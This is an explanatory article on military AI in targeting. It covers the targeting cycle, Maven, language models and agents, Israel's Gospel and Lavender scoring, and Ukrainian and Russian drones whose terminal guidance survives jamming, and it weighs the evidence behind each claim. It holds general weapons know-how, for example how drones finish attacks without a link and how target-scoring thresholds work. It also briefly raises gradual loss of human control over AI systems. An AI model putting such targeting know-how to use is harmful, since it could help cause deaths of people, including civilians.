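# Military AI and the final step: from choosing targets to the risk of nuclear war and extinction

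## What is the final step in a decision to use force?

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work that once required trained people, such as searching surveillance footage, ranking possible targets, planning attacks and steering weapons. Much of it only provides recommendations, but some controls weapons that can select and attack a target without anyone's approval. Neither use is new, but machine-learning programs can now merge many streams of data into a target list, and armed forces have reportedly begun to adopt large language models (AI systems, trained on text, that can answer questions, write plans and operate software) to help plan attacks.

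The final step in a decision to use force is the act that releases force and that nobody can call back, such as firing a weapon or ordering a nuclear launch. Most of the decision before that point is reversible. An analyst can take a name off a list, and a commander can withdraw an approval while the aircraft is still on its way. Arguments about military AI often focus on whether a machine could take the final step, but it also matters how much is left to decide when a person takes it.

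### One strike, from sighting to crater

At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, two weeks into the US invasion of Iraq, someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. According to *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017), the Americans re-routed a B-1 bomber at 2:48 p.m., and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater at the target. The strike did not kill Saddam, and US troops captured him that December.

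The strike predates today's AI, but armed forces now fit AI into the same procedure, called the targeting cycle. It runs from finding a target through identifying, tracking and approving it to striking it and assessing the result. Versions differ between countries. *JP 3-60* (2018), the latest public edition of the US joint manual on targeting, divides the version for urgent targets into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

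Finding starts with a sensor reading or a report, like the one from Baghdad. Staff then pursue the lead, keep looking, discard it or put the place on a no-strike list. Software can do much of the searching. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, describe programs that reportedly nominate a person as a target because the person's habits correlate with those of existing suspects. The US military also uses Maven, its AI targeting programme, in this part of the cycle.

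To fix a target, staff turn more sensors on it, confirm what or who it is, and determine its exact location. Software can check whether reports from different sensors agree. Staff also estimate how long the target will stay open to attack, which sets the deadline for everyone who handles the case afterwards. They then track the target. If the sensors lose it, staff will probably have to fix it again and may have to find it again. Software can do much of the tracking. One Israeli system reportedly follows mobile-phone locations and alerts its operators when a chosen person reaches a given place.

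The step that the manual calls "target" is the decision to use force. Staff check that an attack would serve the commander's aims and comply with the laws of war and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may shoot). They estimate the harm to civilians, match a weapon to the target and propose an option. Someone with the authority to do so then approves or refuses it. A program can suggest the weapon, compare plans and help estimate civilian harm.

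In the engage step, a controller transmits the order, and the crew must receive and understand it. Identification continues throughout, in case something changes that should affect the attack. In Baghdad, the bombs hit no more than about twelve minutes after the bomber was re-routed, and for part of that time a radio call could still have stopped it. The release of the bombs was the final step. After an attack, staff assess the damage, again with software if they have it, and consider whether to attack again.

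According to *JP 3-60*, finding, fixing, tracking and assessing draw mostly on intelligence, while targeting and engaging draw on labour and decisions. Software could therefore carry out most of the cycle without changing the approval step. But even without AI, the manual allows an aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons to complete the steps with far less coordination and a much shorter approval.

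In the Baghdad case, about 48 of the 60 minutes had passed before the bomber turned towards the target. Whether the report was false or out of date, the crew probably could not have corrected it, however careful they were.

### Support systems, autonomous weapons and the loop

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions, but a person gives the order. It may only flag a vehicle in a video, or it may forecast where enemy troops will move or propose a complete plan of attack.

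An autonomous weapon does not need such an order for each attack. The US Department of Defense (DoD, 2023) defines it in Directive 3000.09 as a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021) is concerned that the person who activates the weapon does not choose or know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

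People still make a decision, but earlier and in more general terms. They might choose a type of target, an area and a length of time, and the weapon's sensors and software then determine the specific target, place and time. This doesn't require AI, and some classifications count landmines as autonomous weapons.

Writers usually describe the person's position in relation to a "loop" of decision and action. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches the loop terms to the Pentagon's own categories.

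| The person is | What the person can do | Example | Nearest Pentagon category |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Must approve each attack | A Patriot air-defence battery in manual mode, where the operator decides whether to fire | Semi-autonomous |
| On the loop | Can stop an attack | The Altius, a US drone that its maker, Anduril, markets as having an "operator on the loop" | Operator-supervised autonomous |
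| Out of the loop | Cannot intervene in time | The Harpy, an Israeli drone of the early 1990s that detects and destroys radar transmitters | Autonomous |

The same machine can fit more than one row of the table. A Patriot battery also has an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages targets without waiting for the operator. The Altius can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call on each target. A hardware specification therefore won't always show who takes the final step, because that can depend on how the unit is operating the weapon at the time.

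The line is even harder to draw for groups of targets. Under the directive, a weapon remains semi-autonomous if an operator has selected a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. In a Just Security example, a drone swarm is sent against a formation that aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether a person has selected those tanks if the drones then hunt them down one by one. There is no international definition to fall back on either. Governments have debated these weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, and in November 2026 they agreed only to keep working for another two years, the Turkish outlet Anews reported.

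Official American thinking has also begun to shift from a person in the loop toward a person on the loop. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it. Bloomberg News saw the text, and its report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes a passage on future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put a person on the loop. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements can be true, because the passage concerns future systems and the official was describing present practice.

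### How software shapes a step it does not take

In a hypothetical case, a program scans the phone records of 10,000 people, flags 100 of them, and shows a commander the ten with the highest scores, each with a note that the person will stay within reach for fifteen minutes. The commander rejects four and approves six. A person made every decision to attack, but nobody looked at the other 9,900 people or chose the order in which the ten appeared, and the commander had fifteen minutes to think because of the program's estimate.

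Blanchard and Bruun make the general point that software which ranks targets influences which ones its users see and concentrate on. They also distinguish two ways that harm can follow from a false positive, in which the software wrongly flags a person or object as a target. (The term also covers a harmless signal that someone or something reads as an attack.) An autonomous weapon will attack unless something prevents it, while a decision-support system does harm only if a person believes the result and acts on it.

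How much protection that person provides depends largely on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. If the bias is strong enough, Blanchard and Bruun warn, the user can become a passive approver, though the arrangement would still count as having a human in the loop.

Filtering can also help, because a commander who does not have to read every intelligence report can pay more attention to the difficult ones, and some quantities of data are too large for any human staff to read. The ICRC wants people, not software, to judge whether an attack is lawful, but it told the United Nations that well-designed support systems, properly used, may reduce harm to civilians. Several targeting experts in the NDTV report hope for a modest tool that would automatically check each target against public maps and send any anomaly to a person for review. Such a check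 could reveal a school that staff had missed, though a different filter could just as easily hide it.

Definitions that cover only the weapon leave all of this out. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from a Washington research institute, argues for treating the software "kill chain" (the sequence from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system in its own right. There is a good case for that, at least where the software determines most of what the approving officer knows. But it would be hard to decide which software to count, since a spreadsheet of targets also shapes what a commander sees.

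### Two different final steps

So far, the final step has meant the use of a weapon on people. The phrase also covers an act that sets off a nuclear war or leads to loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The worst result of either would be an existential outcome, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. A war that killed hundreds of millions of people would be a catastrophe but not an existential outcome if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

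Evidence about the final step in a conventional strike does not carry over to the final step in a nuclear launch. Conventional strikes are common, and investigators can visit the sites and, given access, count how often the software was wrong. No two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war, so researchers have no comparable record and must work from false alarms, exercises, simulations and what governments disclose about their systems.

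Nuclear orders also go through a different system, called nuclear command and control. It consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures a state uses to order the use of its nuclear weapons, launch them or withhold them. A drone program that mistakes a tractor for a tank is not part of that system. Its mistake could still contribute to a nuclear war through escalation, which is an intended or unintended rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. But leaders would normally have further choices to make before then, and no one could predict those choices from the drone's error rate.

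Even if no state lets a computer launch its nuclear missiles, battlefield software could still be inaccurate. A president with minutes to decide could also have a false picture of what the warning sensors had detected, because software can shape that decision in the same way that it shapes a commander's.

Loss of control fits the idea of a final step least well, since it might involve no shot and no launch order. Governments could hand over one function after another to AI systems, each for a sensible reason, until they could no longer take them back. They might recognize the last reversible handover only in hindsight.

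Campaigners sometimes treat these dangers as the same. Human Rights Watch (2026) issued a statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots before the November conference in Geneva. In it, a Human Rights Watch official spoke of "the existential dangers posed by autonomous weapons systems". The specific concerns in the statement include unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and weaker accountability. These are serious, but the statement does not explain how they could lead to extinction.

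### The claim, in parts that evidence can test

The broadest claim about military AI is that the outcome of battles and the survival of humanity may both depend on how much of the decision to use force people hand to machines. People who want faster automation and people who want to ban it can both accept this claim.

The evidence people cite for autonomy's contribution in war is often about something slightly different. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report on a new US command for autonomous warfare, describes cheap AI-driven systems as "decisive" in recent conflicts and gives an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. That estimate is for drones in general, and a remotely piloted drone may leave every targeting decision to its pilot, so the figure can't be used to determine what autonomy contributed.

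It helps to break the claim up:

1. *Software already chooses, or in effect chooses, whom armed forces attack.* Records of particular systems and strikes can establish this, though the public record often leaves unclear how much a person did in a given attack.
2. *Automation leaves people too little time for judgement.* Testing this takes timings, and also some idea of how long a sound judgement needs. The Baghdad strike took an hour and still did not kill the man it was meant for.
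3. *A person who must approve an attack will catch the machine's errors.* Experimenters can give people wrong recommendations and count how many they accept. Whether the result holds for a tired officer in a real war is harder to say.
4. *Handing over more changes who wins and how many civilians die.* The comparison has to be with what the same forces would have done without the software, which no casualty total can supply.
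5. *AI makes a nuclear launch more likely,* through a false warning, bad advice or escalation that no leader wanted. All the evidence here is indirect.
6. *Military AI could lead to an existential outcome.* Even proof that AI had made a nuclear launch more likely would leave this open, because a launch need not become a general nuclear war and people might survive one. Loss of control would need separate evidence, since it could come about without any launch at all.

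## How do militaries use AI to find and choose targets?

The US military's main targeting software grew out of a backlog of video. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded far more footage than analysts could watch, and nobody ever looked at some of it. Satellites added to the problem. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) repeats an estimate from Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its imagery.

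In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven, a team that would apply machine learning to drone footage. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, ran it. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over. According to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), Cukor also wanted to use AI to connect intelligence work more closely with operations. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps shared that interest and tested successive versions of the software in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, so that they would quickly learn what had failed. The result was the Maven Smart System, which is what people now usually mean by "Maven".

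Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) reports that the first big Maven contract, in May 2024, was worth $480 million and that the Pentagon raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion a year later. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of September, a status that gives it a protected line in the defence budget for several years.

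### A target's path through Maven

Maven starts with data feeds, including drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. The version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 feeds in 2024, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites. Many of the older systems used incompatible formats, and analysts sometimes had to compare printouts from terminals in different places. Cukor said in 2026 that staff used to spend 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it.

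Computer-vision programs then search the images for objects such as vehicles. Trained on millions of labelled pictures, they draw a yellow box around each possible target. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. A yellow box means only that part of the image resembles a category in the training pictures. It doesn't show who is inside a vehicle or why it is there, so an analyst is supposed to confirm or correct the label. The programs can also become less accurate without warning. Probasco reports that soldiers in one exercise noticed detection get worse as the weather changed and had to ask the developers for an improved version.

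The next step is fusion, which puts all this on one map with the positions of friendly forces and civilians. Aalok Mehta, who directs the AI centre at CSIS, described Maven to Al-Monitor (2026) as "essentially an overlay". An analyst who sees a yellow box in a drone video can check it against radar or an intercepted call without leaving the screen. This should catch some mistakes, but it won't help if two feeds repeat the same wrong report, which might look like confirmation on a crowded map.

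A user can turn a detection into a proposed target with only a few mouse clicks. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*, a hostile commentary, quotes a Pentagon demonstration of this step: "left click, right click, left click". A recommendation program then lists and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could carry out the strike. The user can compare them by distance, fuel and time needed.

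Official descriptions explain this ranking of weapons much better than they explain any ranking of targets. The news site Hvylya, relaying other reporting, says operators prioritize the targets themselves in a part of Maven called the Target Workbench, though the detection programs have already influenced what they see.

In the Workbench, operators also approve or reject targets and send orders to the weapons. The version developed by the 18th Airborne Corps passes each request up the chain of command to whoever has the authority to approve it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, promised in March 2026 that humans will always decide "what to shoot and what not to shoot and when to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*).

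Officials describe Maven as a decision-support system. CSIS goes further and claims that it can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The evidence CSIS offers is about speed and the number of staff, and doesn't show how often the decisions were right.

### Maven's numbers and the officials behind them

Most of the publicly available numbers on Maven come from people who run or promote it. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports the latest ones from a conference in September 2026.

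| Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January 2026 | James Mazol, deputy undersecretary of defense for research and engineering | Everyone who uses Maven, for any purpose |
| 13,000 targets struck in 38 days | Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer | US strikes in the 2026 war with Iran, which Maven "helped" carry out |
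| 1,000 recommendations an hour | Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), at second hand | What the software can produce |
| About 20 staff matching a cell of more than 2,000 | People whom Probasco interviewed and does not name | Performance in exercises |

Maven now also handles logistics, supply chains and budget data, as Executive Gov's *Cameron Stanley* reports, so many of its 100,000 users may never see a target. The number of users is probably still rising, since *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reported in October that every Marine command could now use it. Stanley has also said that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, which Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, took as a sign of how far it has spread.

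There are reasons to be cautious about the figure of 1,000 recommendations an hour. Tom's Hardware takes it from another outlet's account of a Palantir conference in March 2026 and calls Whitworth the NGA's director at the time, but Hvylya dates his retirement to November 2025. The number had also appeared in 2024, when Probasco described a hope among Army leaders that firing units would one day make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Producing 1,000 recommendations is a much smaller achievement than making 1,000 good decisions. At that rate Maven would produce 24,000 recommendations a day, and US forces struck a little over 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. Either people rejected most of Maven's recommendations, or 1,000 an hour is a maximum rate that is seldom needed.

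CSIS calls that first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That may be right, but planners can prepare a war's opening targets well in advance, so the total does not show how much the software added.

The most quoted comparison is of 20 people with 2,000. The 2,000 were the staff behind the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a cell many people consider the most efficient in US military history. The figure of 20 comes from Scarlet Dragon, an exercise in which units fired live rounds at practice targets and no enemy shot back. It excludes the developers at 21 or more companies who built the software and kept adjusting it. The saving in staff is probably real, but we can't tell from an exercise how much of it would remain in a war against an enemy who hides and jams sensors.

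### What language models and agents add

A computer-vision program can find forty trucks but can't explain what they are doing, and the armed forces hope large language models will help with that. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the NGA, told Manson that a language model can take in thousands of detections, look for patterns over time, help an analyst interpret what an enemy intends and develop possible responses. Suppose the forty trucks have gathered at the same depot three nights running. A language model might describe that pattern and predict that an attack is likely. An analyst can check the pattern by looking at the pictures, but the prediction is an interpretation that the pictures alone can't confirm.

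CSIS has seen unpublished Palantir documents that list several such tools in Maven. One analyses documents that a user uploads, and another lets users set up an assistant with access to their organisation's information. There is also a library that helps officials work out which intelligence they may share with allies. These details are Palantir's own description of a product it sells. In Manson's book, an unnamed NGA official claims that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. This is weak evidence because the estimate is anonymous and comes from inside the agency that helped to run Maven.

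Until now, Maven's language model has been Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and the press has reported that US forces used it through Maven in the war with Iran. The Pentagon and Anthropic have since fallen out over the terms of use. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed to supply models for classified networks, but at the time CSIS wrote, it was unclear whether any of those models would go into Maven.

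Software agents are programs, usually built around a language model, that go further by working through tasks of several steps and operating other software along the way. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched a project called Agent Network. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for a commander "within seconds". According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, the first uses will include "predictive targeting", and the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America are partners. Stanley promised that human judgement would stay at the centre of every targeting decision. These details come from the launch announcement, and the system still had to undergo testing. *Agentic-AI tool aims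 to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) adds that people remain worried about the power of such agents and who governs them.

In the Maven demonstrations, an analyst starts the work by picking a detection and asking for options. With agents scanning all the time, software would start it and determine which matters reach a commander and when. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine describes something close to this.

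Whitworth said that by June 2026 Maven would begin to send commanders intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated", with no human involved in producing or distributing it. If that has happened, the commander who receives such a report is the first person who could notice a mistake in it, and may also be the person who approves the strike.

### The Gospel: a bank of buildings

The other systems that outsiders know in some detail are Israeli. Habsora, Hebrew for "the gospel", picks out buildings and other physical objects. In an online statement last updated in October 2026, the Israeli military (IDF, 2024) says it first used the system operationally in 2021.

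RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* describes a targeting directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts, which Israel created because its forces had run short of targets. Before a war starts, the staff build a "bank" of targets using drone footage, intercepted communications, other surveillance data, public information and records of how people and groups move. The Gospel, an AI system, processes this material and produces the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other objects. An analyst then vets each recommendation, and approved ones enter the bank, according to The Jerusalem Post, which cites an earlier *Washington Post* story. An intelligence official quoted in that story, which the NZ Herald also carried, said that an officer must sign off on every recommendation.

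+972 Magazine, an independent outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, gave a darker account in 2023. As The Conversation summarises it, the Gospel generates targets "almost automatically", and a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". According to media reports collected by Human Rights Watch (2024), the Gospel's categories include the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", which are civilian structures that the military attacks to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas. If those reports are right, people made the most troubling choice when they decided that such buildings belonged on a target list, before the software found more of them.

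GRIP (2025), a Belgian peace-research institute, says the system produces up to 100 targets a day, while human analysts produced about 50 a year. The true gain is probably smaller than the 730-fold increase calculated from these figures, because the first is a peak and the second is an annual total from before the war, when there was less reason to hurry.

### Lavender: how a person becomes a target

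Lavender identifies people as potential targets. The main account is *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), a +972 investigation based on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and used AI to generate targets. They said that the system was meant to mark every suspected member of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, however junior. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the officers' accounts, summarised the method as giving almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and treating people with high scores as potential targets.

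The best technical evidence comes from the military itself. In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence service, gave a presentation about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which his unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that this was either Lavender or a tool with the same technology underneath. The presentation describes a method called positive-unlabelled learning:

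1. Analysts give the program a group of people whom they believe to be militants. These are the "positives".
2. Everyone else in the data stays unlabelled. Most of them are civilians, but some are militants whom nobody has identified.
3. The program looks for features that are more common among the positives than in the rest of the population.
4. It then scores each unlabelled person by how closely he or she matches those features.

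A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the unit's commander, suggests that the features might include sharing a chat group with a known suspect and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. In wartime, many civilians would also move or change phones repeatedly.

The method has a weakness that better computers don't remove. Suppose analysts have labelled a fifth of all militants, and that among people with a certain pattern of calls and movements, 10% carry the label. If the labels are spread evenly, the true share of militants with that pattern is the labelled share divided by the fraction that analysts have found:

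*share of militants = 0.10 ÷ 0.20 = 50%*

If analysts had found two-fifths of all militants, the same data would give 25%. The answer depends on how many militants remain unidentified, which the analysts don't know. The labeled militants are also unlikely to be representative, since an intelligence service tends to know the members who use phones carelessly or have many contacts. In that case the program will find people who resemble the militants Israel already knew about. Nobody outside the military knows whether or how Lavender deals with this.

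Human Rights Watch also worries that the labels may be too broad. Israeli law defines terrorist groups broadly, and the military has used those definitions to ban some Palestinian human rights organisations. If the training data used similarly broad definitions, the program would learn to look for people who are not fighters.

A person becomes a target only if their score reaches a threshold, which officers reportedly choose. Suppose a program scores a million people, and 10,000 of them score 90 or above, while 25,000 score 80 or above. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 would add 15,000 people to the list, although none of them has done anything new. The added people would also resemble known militants less than those already on the list, so a larger share of them would likely be false positives. Whoever sets the threshold may have more influence over who dies than any officer who reviews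 names afterwards. If Lavender works as the officers described, the 37,000 figure must also have depended on a threshold.

According to Abraham's sources, officers did little to check the names. The army gave them sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists early in the war and did not require them to examine the underlying intelligence. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The officers knew that the system made errors in about 10% of cases, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that the military reportedly considered this rate tolerable. Officers then used Where's Daddy?, the Israeli phone-tracking system, to strike people after they had entered their family homes, usually at night.

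### The Israeli military's denial

The IDF rejects this account and calls the claim that its systems select targets autonomously "completely false". It describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence, and says a person's presence in it is not enough to make him a target. According to the IDF, a trained analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after weighing the expected civilian harm in that specific attack. The IDF also says the tools make errors less likely.

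In both accounts a person approves the strike, so even on +972's version Lavender is not an autonomous weapon. The accounts contradict each other on how much checking was required. The IDF says its procedures don't allow an analyst to rely on these tools alone, while the officers say the army told them they could do more or less that. Written rules are poor evidence of what people did in the first weeks of a war, but the officers' testimony is also limited, because there are only six of them, all anonymous, and outsiders can't question them. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

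The claim that a scoring tool exists looks well supported, because an officer of Unit 8200 described one in public before the war. "Database" is a strange word for it, unless the military means another part of the system. The figures of 37,000 people, 20 seconds and 10% are much less well supported. They rest on what the officers told +972, and the later articles and reports that cite them mostly repeat that one investigation.

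### Ukraine, Russia and China

Much less is public about the other large users. The American system Maven supplied target coordinates to Ukrainian forces in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware. Ukraine also has its own digital battle map, Delta, which combines drone video and troop reports on one display, roughly as Maven's fusion step does. It is unclear from this how often software, rather than a drone pilot or an artillery officer, proposes the target.

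Tom's Hardware, citing CSIS, reports that Russian forces strike an estimated 300 targets a day in Ukraine with unmanned systems, and that the data they collect feed two AI platforms, Platform-GNS and Avtomat. Like the estimate of drone casualties, this figure doesn't show what software contributed. It also isn't clear whether the two platforms recommend targets or mainly store and sort what the drones record.

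The evidence on China comes from its military's procurement requests. Researchers at Georgetown University reviewed thousands of them and found requests for AI decision-support systems and for AI to counter American naval forces and manipulate information. The military wrote these requests for suppliers, so they are probably a better guide to its plans than its speeches about "intelligentized warfare". But they show only what the military wanted to buy, not whether anyone delivered systems that work.

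## Which weapons can attack without a person approving the target?

With Maven and Lavender, a person gives the order to attack. Some weapons can attack without an order for each target, and armed forces have used a few of them for decades. A person who lays a landmine, for example, chooses where it will explode but not who will step on it or when.

Those three questions (which target, where and when) are a good way to sort such weapons, beginning with those that leave the least open.

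### Ship guns and radar hunters

The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun in service since about 1980, can find an incoming missile, track it and open fire without an order from the crew. The crew decides how long the automatic mode stays on, and the gun can only hit targets near the ship. Within those limits, the radar and computer select what to fire at and when, based mainly on how fast an object is moving and whether it is heading for the ship. Aegis, the combat system on larger American warships, also has an automatic mode, as does the Patriot missile system.

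There is a strong case for letting defensive weapons fire at incoming missiles without human approval, because a missile can cross the last few kilometres in seconds and almost no civilian aircraft fly low and fast at a warship. The case is weaker where friendly or civilian aircraft share the sky. Patriot batteries, for example, shot down allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The Harpy's operators decide less before the attack. They launch it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. The Harpy is a loitering munition, meaning that it circles over the area until it detects a target, in this case a radar signal of a type stored in its memory. It then dives at the transmitter. The operators choose the type of target and the area, but not the particular radar or the minute of the attack, so their final step is the launch. Radar signals are fairly safe targets because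 few civilians own air-defence radars, but the signal doesn't show whether the radar is next to a hospital.

### How a small drone finishes an attack by itself

Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a live video feed. The last few hundred metres of the flight are often the hardest. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that drown out radio signals within 200–300 metres, according to CSIS's March 2025 study *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Hills and buildings also block the radio link, and Ukrainian jammers sometimes cut off Ukrainian drones.

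Terminal guidance lets the drone complete that last stretch without the pilot. CSIS describes two Ukrainian systems, VGI-9 and a module from a company named The Fourth Law, that work in much the same way:

1. The pilot flies the drone to the area and searches the video for a target. If jamming starts on the way, VGI-9 can hold the drone's height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed zone.
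2. The pilot finds a target, such as a moving truck, and flips a switch. In The Fourth Law's system, a red square appears around the truck.
3. Software on the drone takes over. One algorithm follows the truck in the video and another controls the flight, while a neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline.
4. The drone enters the jammed zone and loses its link. It no longer needs one, because the camera and the computer are both on board.
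5. The drone steers itself into the truck. With VGI-9, the pilot can still nudge it towards a weak spot for as long as the link lasts.

*Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*, a Vietnamese article from VTC News, describes one such attack near the Russian-held village of Borysivka. Jamming had already brought down two piloted drones sent to a warehouse where a Russian drone team was thought to be hiding. A third crew used a Bumblebee, a drone from former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. The navigator checked the camera image against a digital map, and the pilot locked on to the target and handed control to the drone. The drone lost its link near the ground but still hit the outer wall, though nobody knows whether it hurt anyone inside.

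A person chose that warehouse, so the Bumblebee was not acting as an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. But when a drone is about to lose its link, flipping the switch is the final step. The crew could not have called the drone back if a family had walked up to the wall a few seconds later.

Russia uses the same method. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes its use on the Molniya, a winged drone made of foam and plywood that first cost about $300. Bondar reports about 2,200 launches of one version in September 2025, compared with about 400 of the Lancet, a loitering munition that costs around $50,000. All mass-produced Molniyas have basic AI functions, but their guidance follows a moving shape that stands out from its background and does not recognise whether that shape is a tank.

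### Do the hit rates hold up?

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. On average, it takes one divided by the hit rate to get a hit:

*at 15%: 1 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 7 drones*

*at 75%: 1 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.3 drones*

This roughly fits another CSIS figure, that one or two drones can now do what once took eight or nine.

CSIS also says that strikes become three to four times more likely to succeed with the guidance, but going from 15% to 75% is a fivefold gain. The lower figures have a clearer source, since Ukrainian operators told CSIS that most cheap FPV missions succeed 10–15% of the time and that very skilled pilots reach 30–50%. CSIS's summary gives no source for the 70–80%. The study draws on interviews with Ukrainian officers and with companies, some of which sell the guidance, and it does not present a trial in which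 similar crews attacked similar targets with and without it. The definition of a "hit" also seems generous, because the drone only has to strike within a "reasonable radius".

Terminal guidance probably helps a lot, especially for less skilled pilots. A good pilot who already hits half the time has much less to gain. The 70–80% figure can't be treated as a measured result.

The results evidently persuaded Ukraine to buy more. In 2024 it began purchasing 10,000 AI-guided drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it purchased in 2025, and called the result "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". If half the drones became three to four times as likely to hit and nothing else changed, total hits would rise only by a factor of 2 to 2.5.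 The rest of the claimed increase would have to come from a larger fleet or some other improvement.

### Why jamming leads to more autonomy

Jamming can't disrupt a drone that doesn't rely on signals, so each side has a reason to move functions from the pilot to the drone whenever the other side's jamming improves. A steep dive can also break a drone's satellite link, as a Ukrainian analyst explains in UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. Some drones instead trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, but the cable adds weight and leaves less room for explosives.

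Terminal guidance works only if the pilot still has a picture when the target comes into view. If jamming covers the whole approach, or if the drone flies far behind the front, nobody can mark a target for it. The military then has to choose a fixed place in advance or let the software find something to attack. If the software does this, no person decides which target the weapon will hit, and perhaps not where or when either.

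### Libya, 2020: what the UN panel wrote

The best-known claim that a weapon has attacked without a person approving the target concerns an offensive near Tripoli in March 2020, when forces of Libya's UN-backed government drove back Khalifa Haftar's troops. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya made the claim in its final report, forwarded by *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. The panel added that these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity", which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

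Some of the press took this as the first time a machine had chosen to kill people. The passage doesn't establish that:

- The word "or" leaves open whether piloted drones or Kargu-2s carried out a given attack.
- The Kargu-2 can steer itself by machine vision, but an operator can also fly it by hand. The passage describes what the weapons could do and does not show which mode anyone used.
- An attack without a data link may only be terminal guidance after a person has marked the target. "Find" does suggest a search, but the quoted passage offers no software or flight record to show one.
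- The panel reported "significant casualties" among Haftar's troops from both kinds of drone. As an article in ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* points out, the panel never said outright that an autonomous drone killed anyone.

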